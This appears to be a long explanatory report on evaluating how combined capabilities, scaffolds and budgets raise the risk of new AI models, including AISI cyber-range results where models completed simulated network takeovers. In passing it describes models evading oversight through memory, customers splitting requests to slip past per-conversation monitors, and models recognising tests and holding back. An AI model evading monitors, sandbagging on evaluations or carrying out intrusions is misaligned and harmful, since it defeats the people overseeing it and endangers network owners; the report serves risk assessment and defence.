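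The method has little evidence behind it so far. Experts from established fields of risk assessment reviewed it during development, and Wisakanto and colleagues report that these experts saw promise in it for finding harmless-looking capabilities that add up to something harmful. A trial of whether assessors find more real combinations with the matrix than without it would be better evidence, but none seems to have been published. The project's website, PRA for AI (short for probabilistic risk assessment), offers the workbook as an "alpha" version from November 2024 and lists a detailed case study among its upcoming additions.

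The interaction step is also optional in PRA for AI's *A Framework for Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems*. Organisations may add it depending on their needs, and only some of the workbook's protocols include the matrix, so an organisation can complete an assessment without examining any pairs. Anyone assessing a successor should choose a protocol that includes the matrix.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the same advice in less detail, telling assessors to go through every category and subcategory and consider the hazards that may arise from their interaction. Its sample entries, including one in which an invalid number makes a car accelerate out of control, have separate fields for the industry, the person involved and the part of the system.

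*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises developers and governments on setting limits for severe risks. It recommends evaluating "capability interactions, and model interactions" with benchmarks and red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. It notes that its eight risk categories overlap, since an attacker could use a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack. Eight categories make only 28 pairs, so a developer who finds the longer lists impractical could at least check these. The paper also warns about combining current models with smaller, specialised AI tools, which a list of only the new model's own abilities would leave out.

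### Working backward from harms

The backward search means starting from a harm and working out what would have to be true for the model to contribute to it. The European code names four risks that developers must always assess: attacks or accidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that under the code, developers should also look for other risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights.

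Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of manipulating a whole society. This requires advanced psychological modelling, which in turn requires sophisticated reasoning and knowledge of human behaviour. Starting from the harm therefore identifies this pair of capabilities without going through a list of pairs. Engineers draw such searches as fault trees, with the harm at the top and the conditions for it branching out below. Where several conditions must hold together, the tree yields a combination of whatever size the harm requires, much like the minimal unsafe sets in Spera's proof.

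The assessor of a successor model can concentrate on pathways that the predecessor could not complete. For each one, the assessor identifies the bottleneck and checks whether any listed change removes it. The predecessor's safety case is the best place to look for bottlenecks, because arguing inability requires explaining why the model could not cause the harm. If the old documents contain only a test score, someone has to check the records of the failed attempts to see where they stopped.

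Four rows for the photo-reading assistant might look like this:

| Harm | What stopped the predecessor | Change that might remove the obstacle | Combination to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking thousands of private people | It could rarely locate a photograph, and customers could run only a few copies | Better photo reading; 10,000 copies | Both changes, with web search |
| A novice making a dangerous pathogen | It could not see what had gone wrong in the laboratory | Better photo reading | Photo reading with knowledge of biology |
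| A model pursuing a hidden plan for weeks | It forgot the plan after every conversation | Memory | Memory with the ability to evade oversight |
| Sabotaging a water-treatment plant | It had no access to the controls | None | None for this release |

The search has reduced 108 pairs and 1,891 triples to three combinations. One is a triple of two new capabilities and web search, which the predecessor already had.

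Naming the right bottleneck takes some care, because the same missing ability can be a bottleneck in one pathway and irrelevant in another. The predecessor forgot each person when the conversation ended, but this was not a bottleneck in the first row, because a user could have saved the results in a spreadsheet. Adding memory therefore does little to make tracking people easier. In the third row, no user is keeping notes on the model's behalf, so forgetting was a bottleneck.

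A pathway can also have more than one bottleneck. The novice in the second row still needs materials and practical skill, and better photo reading may not help much with either. The assessor should record these remaining obstacles because the next release might remove one. Otherwise, successive releases can each remove one obstacle while assessors truthfully report that others remain, until none are left.

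The "None" in the last row depends on an affordance. It is correct for the versions the company sells, but it would become wrong if a customer connected the model to a plant's controls, which the company might never hear about. The European code lets developers set trigger points for lighter tests according to user access, computing power or affordances, so a new tool can prompt a new check of a model that is otherwise the same.

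### What each search misses

The backward search is fast and can find combinations of any size, but it finds only harms somebody has already thought of. Records of past incidents help somewhat. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) caution in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that many incident databases depend on voluntary reports, which may reflect what attracts publicity more than what is likely or severe. Past incidents also reveal little about harms that no earlier model could cause.

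Focusing on pathways that the predecessor could not complete leaves another gap. The predecessor could already misread a medicine label, so there was no bottleneck to list in the table. The forward search found that risk because one of its three questions is about amplification. To find such cases by working backward, the assessor has to add the harms that the predecessor could already cause and check whether any change makes them more frequent or severe.

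Working backward also suits some kinds of cause better than others. A common method is the fishbone diagram, which shows the event as the fish's head and the possible causes as its bones. Ziosi and colleagues cite earlier work that recommends it for frontier AI but describes it as unsuitable for non-linear interactions, such as competition between companies. Because each cause has its own bone, it is hard to show two causes that matter only together. A fault tree shows such combinations better because it marks the points where several conditions must all hold.

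The forward search can find harms that nobody had in mind, because it starts from the model rather than a list of disasters. It can miss combinations of three items, combinations within a single item, and anything missing from the checklist. An assessor who used only the European list would have missed memory. The same earlier work warns that taxonomies can seem more complete than they are, and Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that assessors may fixate on the categories and examples in front of them. Assessors are also likely to tire, and by the ninetieth pair they may be writing "no interaction" out of habit.

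Both searches also assume that people can broadly identify in advance the ways a system might fail. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* says classical probabilistic risk assessment makes the same assumption. The assumption is doubtful for a general-purpose model, and doing both searches does not remove the doubt.

Comparing the results of two searches can still give a rough idea of how many combinations are missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch and mark some animals, make a second catch, and count how many in it already have marks. Suppose one team searches forward and finds 12 combinations worth testing, another searches backward and finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. The teams have found 16 between them, so about four are probably still missing. The calculation assumes that the two searches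 are independent and that all combinations are equally easy to find. In practice both teams will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low, so it is best to treat the result as a minimum.

### Older examples from engineering

Telephone companies met a similar problem when they began adding features to working exchanges. Suppose Ann has blocked calls from her phone to a certain number, and Bob forwards his calls to that number. When Ann calls Bob, she reaches the number she blocked. Call blocking and call forwarding each work as designed, and the fault appears only when both are in use. In another case, a subscriber has both call waiting, which alerts them to a second call during a conversation, and a service that forwards calls when the line is busy. A second call triggers both features, and the exchange has to choose between them. By the 1980s,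 telephone engineers were calling this the feature interaction problem.

These cases suggest starting with pairs of features that respond to the same event or act on the same thing, since those tend to interfere with each other. In the photo-reading assistant, memory and photo location both deal with information about people, so the model could build up a record of where a stranger has been. The comparison with telephone features is limited, because engineers can use a computer to check one telephone feature's written specification against the others, and a model's abilities have no such specification.

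System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, deals with accidents in which every part works as intended. The analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the conditions that could lead to them, then draws a diagram showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back. For each control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow if it is missing, happens when it should not, comes at the wrong time, lasts too long, or stops too soon. Finally, the analyst works out how each harmful case could come about.

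The Boeing 737 MAX shows why such an analysis is useful when a new product builds on an old one. The 737 had been in service since the 1960s, and Boeing added software to the MAX version that pushed the nose down when a sensor showed it was too high. Two MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after false readings from a single sensor on each plane repeatedly triggered the software. The software worked as designed, but it was dangerous in combination with an unreliable sensor and crews who had little preparation for what it would do.

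*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies the method to the most advanced AI models. The paper cites analyses of aviation safety, the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the financial crisis in the same tradition, so the approach is not limited to machinery. For a new AI model, the diagram would include the developer, the monitoring system, the customers and the tools, which makes it harder to overlook affordances. For the photo-reading assistant, it might show that the monitoring system checks one conversation at a time, and that a customer with 10,000 copies can spread a request across thousands of conversations. STPA cannot reveal what the model itself can do, so the analyst needs the list of changes for that.

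### How to recognise a poor list

A reader can often tell from the layout that the developer did not look for combinations. A poor list for the photo-reading assistant might have two rows:

| Change | Result of assessment |
|---|---|
| Better photo reading | Low risk in tests |
| Memory | Low risk in tests |

The list has one row for each ability and none for the pair, so a tester who noticed an interaction would have nowhere to record it. The list also omits the 10,000 copies, perhaps because the sales department made that change and nobody thought of it as part of the model, yet tracking thousands of people depends on those copies.

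Leaving out affordances seems to be a common weakness. Ziosi and colleagues find that many companies' safety frameworks focus on capabilities and propensities and give less systematic attention to affordances and the setting where people use the model. They warn that this can hide the effect of choices about configuration, access and integration with other software.

Other signs are harder to spot. The list may contain only the improvements that the company advertises. It may have entries marked "unchanged" with no score for either model, or old abilities marked "already accepted" with no explanation of what made them acceptable. The last omission is serious because the reason is often a bottleneck, and nobody can check whether the new model has removed a bottleneck they don't know about.

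The report card that Wisakanto and colleagues designed makes one of these omissions easy to see. It puts the risks of single aspects and the risks of interactions in separate columns, and shows the highest level found in each instead of adding the levels. If the interaction column is blank, the reader can ask whether the assessors checked the pairs and found nothing or never checked them.

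## Testing whether a combination adds risk of its own

To find out whether two abilities in a suspicious combination interact, a tester has to measure the risk with neither ability, with each alone, and with both. Testing the abilities separately gives only the first three measurements. Suppose a model completes a simulated break-in 5 percent of the time with neither improvement, 15 percent with better flaw-finding alone, and 20 percent with a better ability to work unattended alone. If the two increases simply add, it will succeed 30 percent of the time with both. The actual rate could be 25 percent or 90 percent, and the tester can find it only by testing the two together.

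Published comparisons can have the same gap. In *DeltaScience* (2026), a set of scientific problems for AI agents, the model HY4 scored 11.0 points higher out of 100 in the DSH scaffold than in the CodeBuddy scaffold. Within CodeBuddy, HY4 scored 5.1 points higher than the smaller HY4 Flash. These results cover three of the four combinations of model and scaffold. Without a score for HY4 Flash in DSH, they don't show whether switching to DSH helps the larger model more than the smaller one.

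### The two-by-two design

In the invented example, the tester adds the missing condition and does 100 runs in each:

| | Old level of unattended work | New level of unattended work |
|---|---|---|
| Old level of flaw-finding | 5% | 20% |
| New level of flaw-finding | 15% | 55% |

Better flaw-finding adds 10 points in the left column and 35 in the right. The difference, 25 points, is the interaction.

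The tasks, prompts, time limits and scoring have to be the same in all four cells. The tester should also mix up the order of the runs, since a software update halfway through could otherwise affect only some cells.

The 55 percent figure matters most for a release decision, and a developer can get it by testing only the new model. The other three cells help explain it by showing that relying on the additive claim would have missed almost half the risk, and that limiting unattended work would cut the success rate to 15 percent.

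### Substitutes for removing a skill

Nobody can cleanly remove a skill from a trained model. Skills share the same internal parameters, so training that suppresses flaw-finding may also damage ordinary programming, or may only make flaw-finding harder to bring out. Testers therefore vary something they can control:

| Comparison | What it isolates | What it confounds |
|---|---|---|
| Old and new model, each with the old and new scaffold | Whether the new model gains more from the new scaffold than the old model does | All the changes from training; all the changes to the scaffold; how well each scaffold suits each model |
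| Tools, memory or step budget switched on and off in one model | The effect of each affordance, alone and with another | The loss of the affordance and the model's lack of practice without it |
| A person hands over the work between steps | Skill at each step, without the ability to carry on alone | The model's work and the person's judgement |

The model-by-scaffold comparison is the easiest to arrange, because both models and both scaffolds already exist. But a scaffold combines several components, such as tools and memory. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, found that the number of tools ranges from none in Aider to 35 in SWE-agent. Some scaffolds keep the full history of the work, while others condense it. If a new scaffold has more tools and a better memory, the comparison cannot show which of them the new model needed, so testers would have to switch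 one component at a time to find out.

A step budget can change an agent's behaviour as well as cut its run short. *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable* (2026) reran searches of an agent's memory after raising the step limit. For the model Qwen3-8B, wrong answers within the budget fell from 38.5 to 9.6 percent, but successes rose by only 1.7 percentage points, because the model often kept searching past the budget instead of giving a wrong answer. A tester can avoid this effect by letting every run finish and then counting how many had succeeded by a given step. That method takes less compute, but it does not show how the model would behave under a real limit.

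Handing over between steps suits the invented company's first model, which lost track after half an hour. A person could restart it every half hour with its own notes. If the person only copies the notes and the model succeeds, that suggests losing track was what limited it. A person who also corrects mistakes may be partly responsible for the success, so the tester needs fixed rules about what the person may say and a record of every intervention.

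### Why interactions need more runs

The standard error is the typical size of the random error in a result. For a success rate p measured over n independent runs, its square is p(1 − p)/n. The interaction uses four such rates, so the tester adds the four squares:

(0.0475 + 0.1275 + 0.16 + 0.2475) / 100 = 0.005825

The square root, about 7.6 percentage points, is the standard error. A 95 percent interval extends roughly two standard errors each way, from 10 to 40 points. The interaction is therefore probably real, but the tester cannot tell whether it is modest or very large.

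The simple difference between 5 and 15 percent involves only two cells, and with 200 runs in total its standard error is about 4.2 points. Measuring the interaction that precisely would take about 1,330 runs, or 333 in each of the four cells. Detecting an interaction half as large with the same confidence would take about four times as many runs as that.

Testing this way is affordable for a few combinations. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs limited to 50 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) cost about $10 on average. At that price, 1,330 runs would cost about $13,000, and doing the same for all 108 pairs for the photo-reading assistant would cost more than $1.4 million.

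These calculations assume independent runs. A hundred runs are often five attempts at each of 20 tasks. Attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so these runs provide less information than attempts at 100 different tasks. Using the same tasks in every cell helps, because an easy task raises all four rates.

When a cell has no successes, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, which understates the uncertainty. If the true success rate were 3 percent, the chance of 100 failures in a row would be 0.97^100, or about 5 percent. So a tester who sees no successes in 100 runs can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about 3 percent. Even if none of the four cells has a success in 100 runs, the combination might still succeed once in every 33 attempts. Lowering the upper bound to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 runs without a success.

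### Additive in what units?

Studies of AI agents often measure effects on the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. In the example, better flaw-finding multiplies the odds by 3.35 and better unattended work multiplies them by 4.75. Multiplying the odds by both factors would give a success rate of 46 percent. The observed 55 percent is higher, but with 100 runs per cell the gap is well within random error. The same 400 runs therefore show a clear interaction in percentage points but no detectable one in odds.

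Researchers may describe effects that multiply the odds as additive, because multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. *Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) gives each model and each scaffold an ability score and adds the two on this logarithmic scale, with no term for particular pairs. The method was tested on combinations not used to fit it, and scored on how well it ranked successes above failures, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.930 on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real software problems, close to the 0.949 of a version fitted to all the data. This is the best evidence that the effects of a model and a scaffold can simply add, but it does not support the additive claim, because effects that add on the logarithmic scale can still leave a 16-point interaction in the success rate, as in the case of 46 percent against a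 predicted 30.

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, added a term for each pair of model and scaffold and found that it improved the fit. Where models and scaffolds overlapped enough to compare, differences between models explained 81 percent of the variation in ability on SWE-bench Verified, differences between scaffolds 14 percent, and particular pairs 5 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks done in a computer terminal, the shares were 88, 8 and 4 percent. The 5 percent share is a sizeable effect because the models ranged from very weak to very strong, which made the total variation large. On SWE-bench Verified, a pair with a predicted success rate of 50 percent would reach about 64 percent with a typical positive deviation. Some of that deviation comes from random variation between runs and differences between versions of a scaffold.

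Bulut also predicted the success rates of unseen model-scaffold pairs. Predictions made by adding percentage points were off by an average of 13.7 points on SWE-bench Verified and 12.1 on Terminal-Bench, compared with 7.4 and 4.1 for the logarithmic method. Part of this gap comes from the simpler method's use of each scaffold's average score, not from the scale. That average is high if developers happened to test the scaffold with strong models, so the method could count a model's strength twice.

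### When the scaffold helps one model more

A scaffold that makes a model check its own work will help a model that is often wrongly confident more than a cautious one, as *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) points out. The clearest test of such differences is a pre-registered experiment, one whose plan is published in advance. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, with three attempts at each. The simplest scaffold, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. Another divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater.

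On the harder questions, moving from ReAct to the three-role scaffold raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 56 to 84 percent, excluding runs affected by a software fault. GPT-5.5 gained only 1.6 points, so the interaction between model and scaffold is about 26 points. GPT-5.5 started higher and had less room to improve, but Starace's statistical test, which used log-odds, still found that scaffold effects differed between models. The main weakness is that ReAct had a different web tool and no text editor, so the result mixes the effect of the roles with the effect of the tools.

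Evidence from public leaderboards is weaker because the teams that submit results choose their own models and scaffolds. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports nine comparisons on SWE-bench Verified in which two models were each tested with the same two scaffolds, and six showed a significant interaction. In one, a scaffold from the company EPAM beat SWE-agent by 95 tasks with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by 51 with Claude Sonnet 4, an interaction of 44 tasks. But the lead of 95 is based on the average of three EPAM submissions with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. If only the lowest were used, the lead would be 30 tasks and the interaction would change sign. The significance test allowed for the choice of tasks but not for this variation between submissions.

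Liu and colleagues also report that a purely additive model explained 98.9 percent of the variation in scores. The model used 16 adjustable numbers to fit 20 cells, so the close fit is only weak evidence that the effects are additive. Repeating every cell is a better check because it can separate the interaction from ordinary variation between runs. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this on medical tasks.

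In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks. Changing the scaffold moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, though the number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times. A test of this size could easily miss an interaction between model and scaffold, because with 50 independent runs for each pairing and success rates near half, the standard error of the interaction would be about 14 points.

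An average over several models can also hide an interaction in propensity. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) tested six models on safety questions with no scaffold and with three different scaffolds, for 60,112 scored runs. Two scaffolds changed the average score by less than a point. The third, map-reduce, splits a question into parts for separate calls to the model. On questions about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Map-reduce also dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the separate calls, so some of the change may come from the question format.

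### Longer runs and larger budgets

Step and token budgets are closer to the invented company's problem, because they control how long a model can work. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measured time horizons on cyber tasks. A time horizon here is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours. At the frontier, the same change raised the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. If the larger budget had added the same number of hours in both cases, the frontier horizon would have reached only 5.3 hours. Instead, the horizons grew by similar ratios, about six times and seven times.

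The effect of a larger reasoning or token budget varies between models. In *Claw-Eval* (2026), raising the reasoning budget from low to high added 23.6 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's score and 2.4 to GPT-5.4's. In a check reported in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), giving Claude Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens barely changed its preliminary result on software tasks.

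Experience can also interact with the number of steps an agent is allowed. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) tested agents that carry out tasks in an environment, with and without lessons from earlier attempts. When the step limit equaled the shortest route, agents without lessons never succeeded, while agents using them in two different ways succeeded 15 and 7 percent of the time. As the limit rose, agents with lessons improved faster than those without, which is a positive interaction.

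*Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found effects that were closer to additive. Web agents improved with five more steps whether or not they had these modules, and their ranking hardly changed. But the limit rose from 15 to 20 steps for the agent without modules and from 10 to 15 for the others, so this was not a proper two-by-two comparison.

### Testing steps or the whole pathway

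An end-to-end test includes everything that happens between steps, such as recovering from a mistake or noticing that an earlier result was wrong. But it is slow, and a failure at the start leaves the later steps untested. Tests of separate steps are shorter and show where the bottleneck is, because each one starts with the previous steps already complete. That clean starting point also makes them less realistic.

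The choice also depends on how rare success is. If each of five steps succeeds 20 percent of the time, the whole pathway succeeds about once in 3,000 attempts, and 100 end-to-end runs will almost certainly produce no successes. Running each step 100 times can give an estimate of the pathway's success rate to within a factor of two or three. But multiplying the five results assumes that the steps are independent, and a combination may be dangerous because its steps are not independent.

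When an agent can retry failed steps, multiplying the steps' success rates can greatly underestimate its chance of completing the whole attack. The earlier attack with five 50 percent steps succeeds about 3 percent of the time, but an agent that notices failures and gets a second independent try at every step succeeds 24 percent of the time. The product can also be too high, because a program that passes the test at step two may contain a fault that makes step four fail.

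Small errors also compound. If the true rate at each of five steps is 90 percent but the tester measures 85 percent, the product of the five rates is 44 percent instead of 59. Similarly, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, found that 95 percent confidence in a fragment of a safety case with seven independent parts required 99.3 percent confidence in each part.

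*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated network attack scored by 32 milestones. Partial credit of this kind is a compromise because it distinguishes a model that gets halfway from one that never starts, but doesn't measure the probability of harm. Going from an average of 10 milestones to 20 may matter little if only the last of the 32 does damage.

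Even an end-to-end test can't be fully realistic when the real task would cause harm, such as breaking into a company. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise by several national AI institutes on fraud and leaks of private information. The institutes used simulated tools to prevent real harm and accepted that this made the tests less realistic. A practical plan is to use step tests to find the likely bottlenecks, then run end-to-end tests on combinations that might remove them.

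### How the results can mislead

A test with weak elicitation understates what the model can do. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million. The error probably differs across the four cells, because AISI found that newer models gain more from extra tokens. A small token budget therefore tends to understate the new model's abilities most and make the interaction look smaller than it is.

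A step limit may be holding down a model's score if the score is still rising at the limit and many runs end there. In *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests computer use when agents' work conflicts, Gemini 3.5 Flash reached a 20-step limit in 89.2 percent of rounds and Claude Opus 5 in 0.5 percent. Doubling the limit raised Gemini's score by 10.0 points and Claude's by 1.8. Gemini still reached the new limit in 44.1 percent of rounds, often because it was repeating itself, so more steps alone might not have helped it much further.

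Scores near 0 or 100 percent cause a different problem. If the first three cells are 50, 80 and 85 percent, the additive prediction is an impossible 115 percent, so even a perfect score in the last cell would produce a negative interaction. Starace encountered this ceiling with questions that involved files. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 already answered all the harder ones correctly with ReAct, so a planning scaffold could not improve their scores.

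A pass mark can also create an interaction. Suppose a model reaches 5 milestones, each of two new abilities adds 3, and a pass requires 10. The model scores 5 with neither ability, 8 with either one and 11 with both. The gains add exactly, but the model passes only with both abilities. This interaction is real if the harm requires ten milestones, but a product of the scoring if the tester chose ten arbitrarily. Repeating the test with easier and harder tasks shows whether the interaction depends on the pass mark. For the same reason, the tester should try more than two levels of a budget. In *EpiBench* (2026), raising the limit on tool calls from 5 to 10 helped agents with research tasks, but raising it from 10 to 15 made almost no difference.

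If a developer has tuned the new scaffold to the new model, the old model may do badly in it for trivial reasons, such as writing commands in the wrong format. This makes the interaction look larger than it is. The usual sign is a crossover, where each model does best in a different scaffold. METR saw one in preliminary results: Claude Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct, and GPT-5 with Triframe, which proposes and compares several actions before each step. A crossover can have other causes, and METR tuned neither scaffold to a particular company's models. Testing a third, general-purpose scaffold and reading the records of failed runs helps to identify the cause. Ge and colleagues warn that tuning may become a bigger problem as developers train models together with specialised scaffolds.

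Software faults can be just as uneven. In Starace's experiment, an error in the connection to Anthropic's models mostly affected the two more structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as failures cut the largest difference between scaffolds for Opus on the harder questions from 28 points to 14. A table of technical errors for each cell would show such a fault.

A model that recognises a test may refuse, hold back or behave unusually well. If the new model recognises tests more often than the old one, the results in the two cells with the new model will be less reliable. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, and compare an obviously artificial version of a task with a more realistic one. If the new model does much worse on the artificial version than on the realistic one, and the old model does equally well on both, test recognition is a likely reason.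 Testers should also record refusals separately from failed attempts, because a refusal is little evidence of what the model could do if someone got past its training.

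## Cyber skill combined with autonomy

The invented company's new model was skilled at finding software flaws and could work unattended for days. This combination is also the best documented one in real models. During 2026, AISI tested successive models on whole attacks against simulated networks, and other testers scored some of the same models on individual skills. Comparing the two sets of results gives some idea of whether an additive claim would have held.

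### The stages of an attack

Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report from a consulting firm that sells cyber defence, divides an attack on a company's network into seven stages:

| Stage | What the attacker does | What it mainly depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gathers information about the target | Keeping the operation going |
| Initial access | Gets into the network | Technical skill |
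| Foothold | Establishes a stable presence | Both |
| Credential access | Obtains login details that widen access | Technical skill |
| Privilege escalation | Gains higher-level access | Technical skill |
| Lateral movement | Moves on to other systems | Keeping the operation going |
| Objective | Takes control of the network | Both |

The last column is a rough judgement and not part of Booz Allen's scheme. Technical skill means knowing how systems work and where they are weak. Keeping an operation going for hours or days means remembering the results of earlier steps, noticing dead ends and trying something else. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other, because a more skilled attacker finishes sooner and has less to keep track of, while a persistent one can try many approaches until one works.

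OpenAI's highest level of cyber risk, "Critical", requires both cyber skill and autonomy. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a high-level goal. OpenAI placed its model GPT-5.6 Sol at a lower level, "High". Before releasing the later GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it could not rule out "Critical" for that model.

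### AISI's simulated networks

A cyber range is a simulated network for practising attacks. In each run, a model is given a machine and a goal, and works alone until it succeeds or the run ends. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, which imitates a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps, from first surveying the network to fully taking it over, and AISI estimates that it would take a person 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run.

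In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10.

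AISI next built a harder range, Zero Energy, which imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models succeeded in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure fault cut one Astra run short.

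| Network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, April version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

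The attacks were cheap. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network's machines ran automatic protection, but no security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, so they could skip part of the break-in. The network was small and had no real users or cloud services. One standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons.

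The success rates are therefore a poor guide to attacks on real companies. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models' cyber abilities, found that the model's skills did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. However, Zorz notes AISI's view that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

These conditions matter less when comparing models. If Sol had the same starting access and a similar budget, something about the Astra models must still explain why they succeeded and Sol did not.

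### Whether separate scores predicted the jump

Irregular also tests models on short, separate tasks. Its scores for Sol and GPT-6 Astra were close:

| Type of task | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Avoiding detection | 51% | 52% |

The average rose by about 7 points. An assessor who treated these gains as three small additions to Sol's risk would not have expected the success rate on Zero Energy to rise from 0% to 100%.

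Multiplying the success rates gives a different answer. If a break-in required 20 tasks in a row like those in the middle row, with one try at each, a model that succeeds at each task 85 percent of the time would complete the break-in in about 4 percent of runs, while a model that never fails would complete it every time. So a 15-point gain in one skill could produce most of the jump, as in the earlier example where an attack's chance of success rose from 1 to 54 percent.

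The results on The Last Ones fit this pattern fairly well. If each of its 32 steps were equally hard and one failure ended the run, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply a success rate of about 95.3 percent per step, and Mythos Preview's average of 22 would imply about 97.6 percent. That small gain would raise the chance of finishing from 21 to 46 percent. Opus 4.6 actually finished 0 of 10 runs and Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10. Both rates are lower than predicted, perhaps because the later steps are harder.

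But an assessor could not have made a firm prediction this way, because nobody knew in advance how many steps Zero Energy would take or how hard they would be. Single tasks are also becoming too easy to show differences, because a perfect score does not measure how much harder a task the model could have done. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on two of Irregular's three types, and OpenAI reports that it scored 100 percent on another test, ExploitBench.

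Perfect scores on single tasks can also overstate a model's ability to carry out a whole attack. AISI's collection of single tasks includes six that it estimates would take an expert more than eight hours. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Yet with up to 100 million tokens, it completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 runs, and the newer version did so in 6 of 10.

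Single-task scores roughly predicted which models would finish The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives AISI's results on expert-level tasks as 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 for Mythos Preview and 52.4 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview each completed the range in a few runs out of ten, and GPT-5.4 had not completed it. A developer could reasonably have used these scores to decide which models needed an end-to-end test, but the scores could not replace that test.

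### What time horizons add

AISI calls its time horizons a measure of autonomy. In February 2026 it estimated that the horizon for cyber tasks, at 80 percent reliability, was doubling every 4.7 months, down from its November 2025 estimate of 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

METR measures time horizons at 50 percent reliability, mostly on software tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that these horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on its new, harder tasks.

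A rough calculation suggests this trend would not have predicted the Zero Energy results either. Suppose a model's chance of success halves each time a task gets longer by one horizon. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, so its true success rate is probably above 78 percent. If Sol failed all 12, its true rate is probably below 22 percent. Going from 22 to 78 percent would require a horizon about six times as long, which would take roughly nine months at METR's rate. OpenAI was already using Sol in early July, and AISI published the Astra results less than five months later. In that time the horizon would have grown by a factor of about 2.5.

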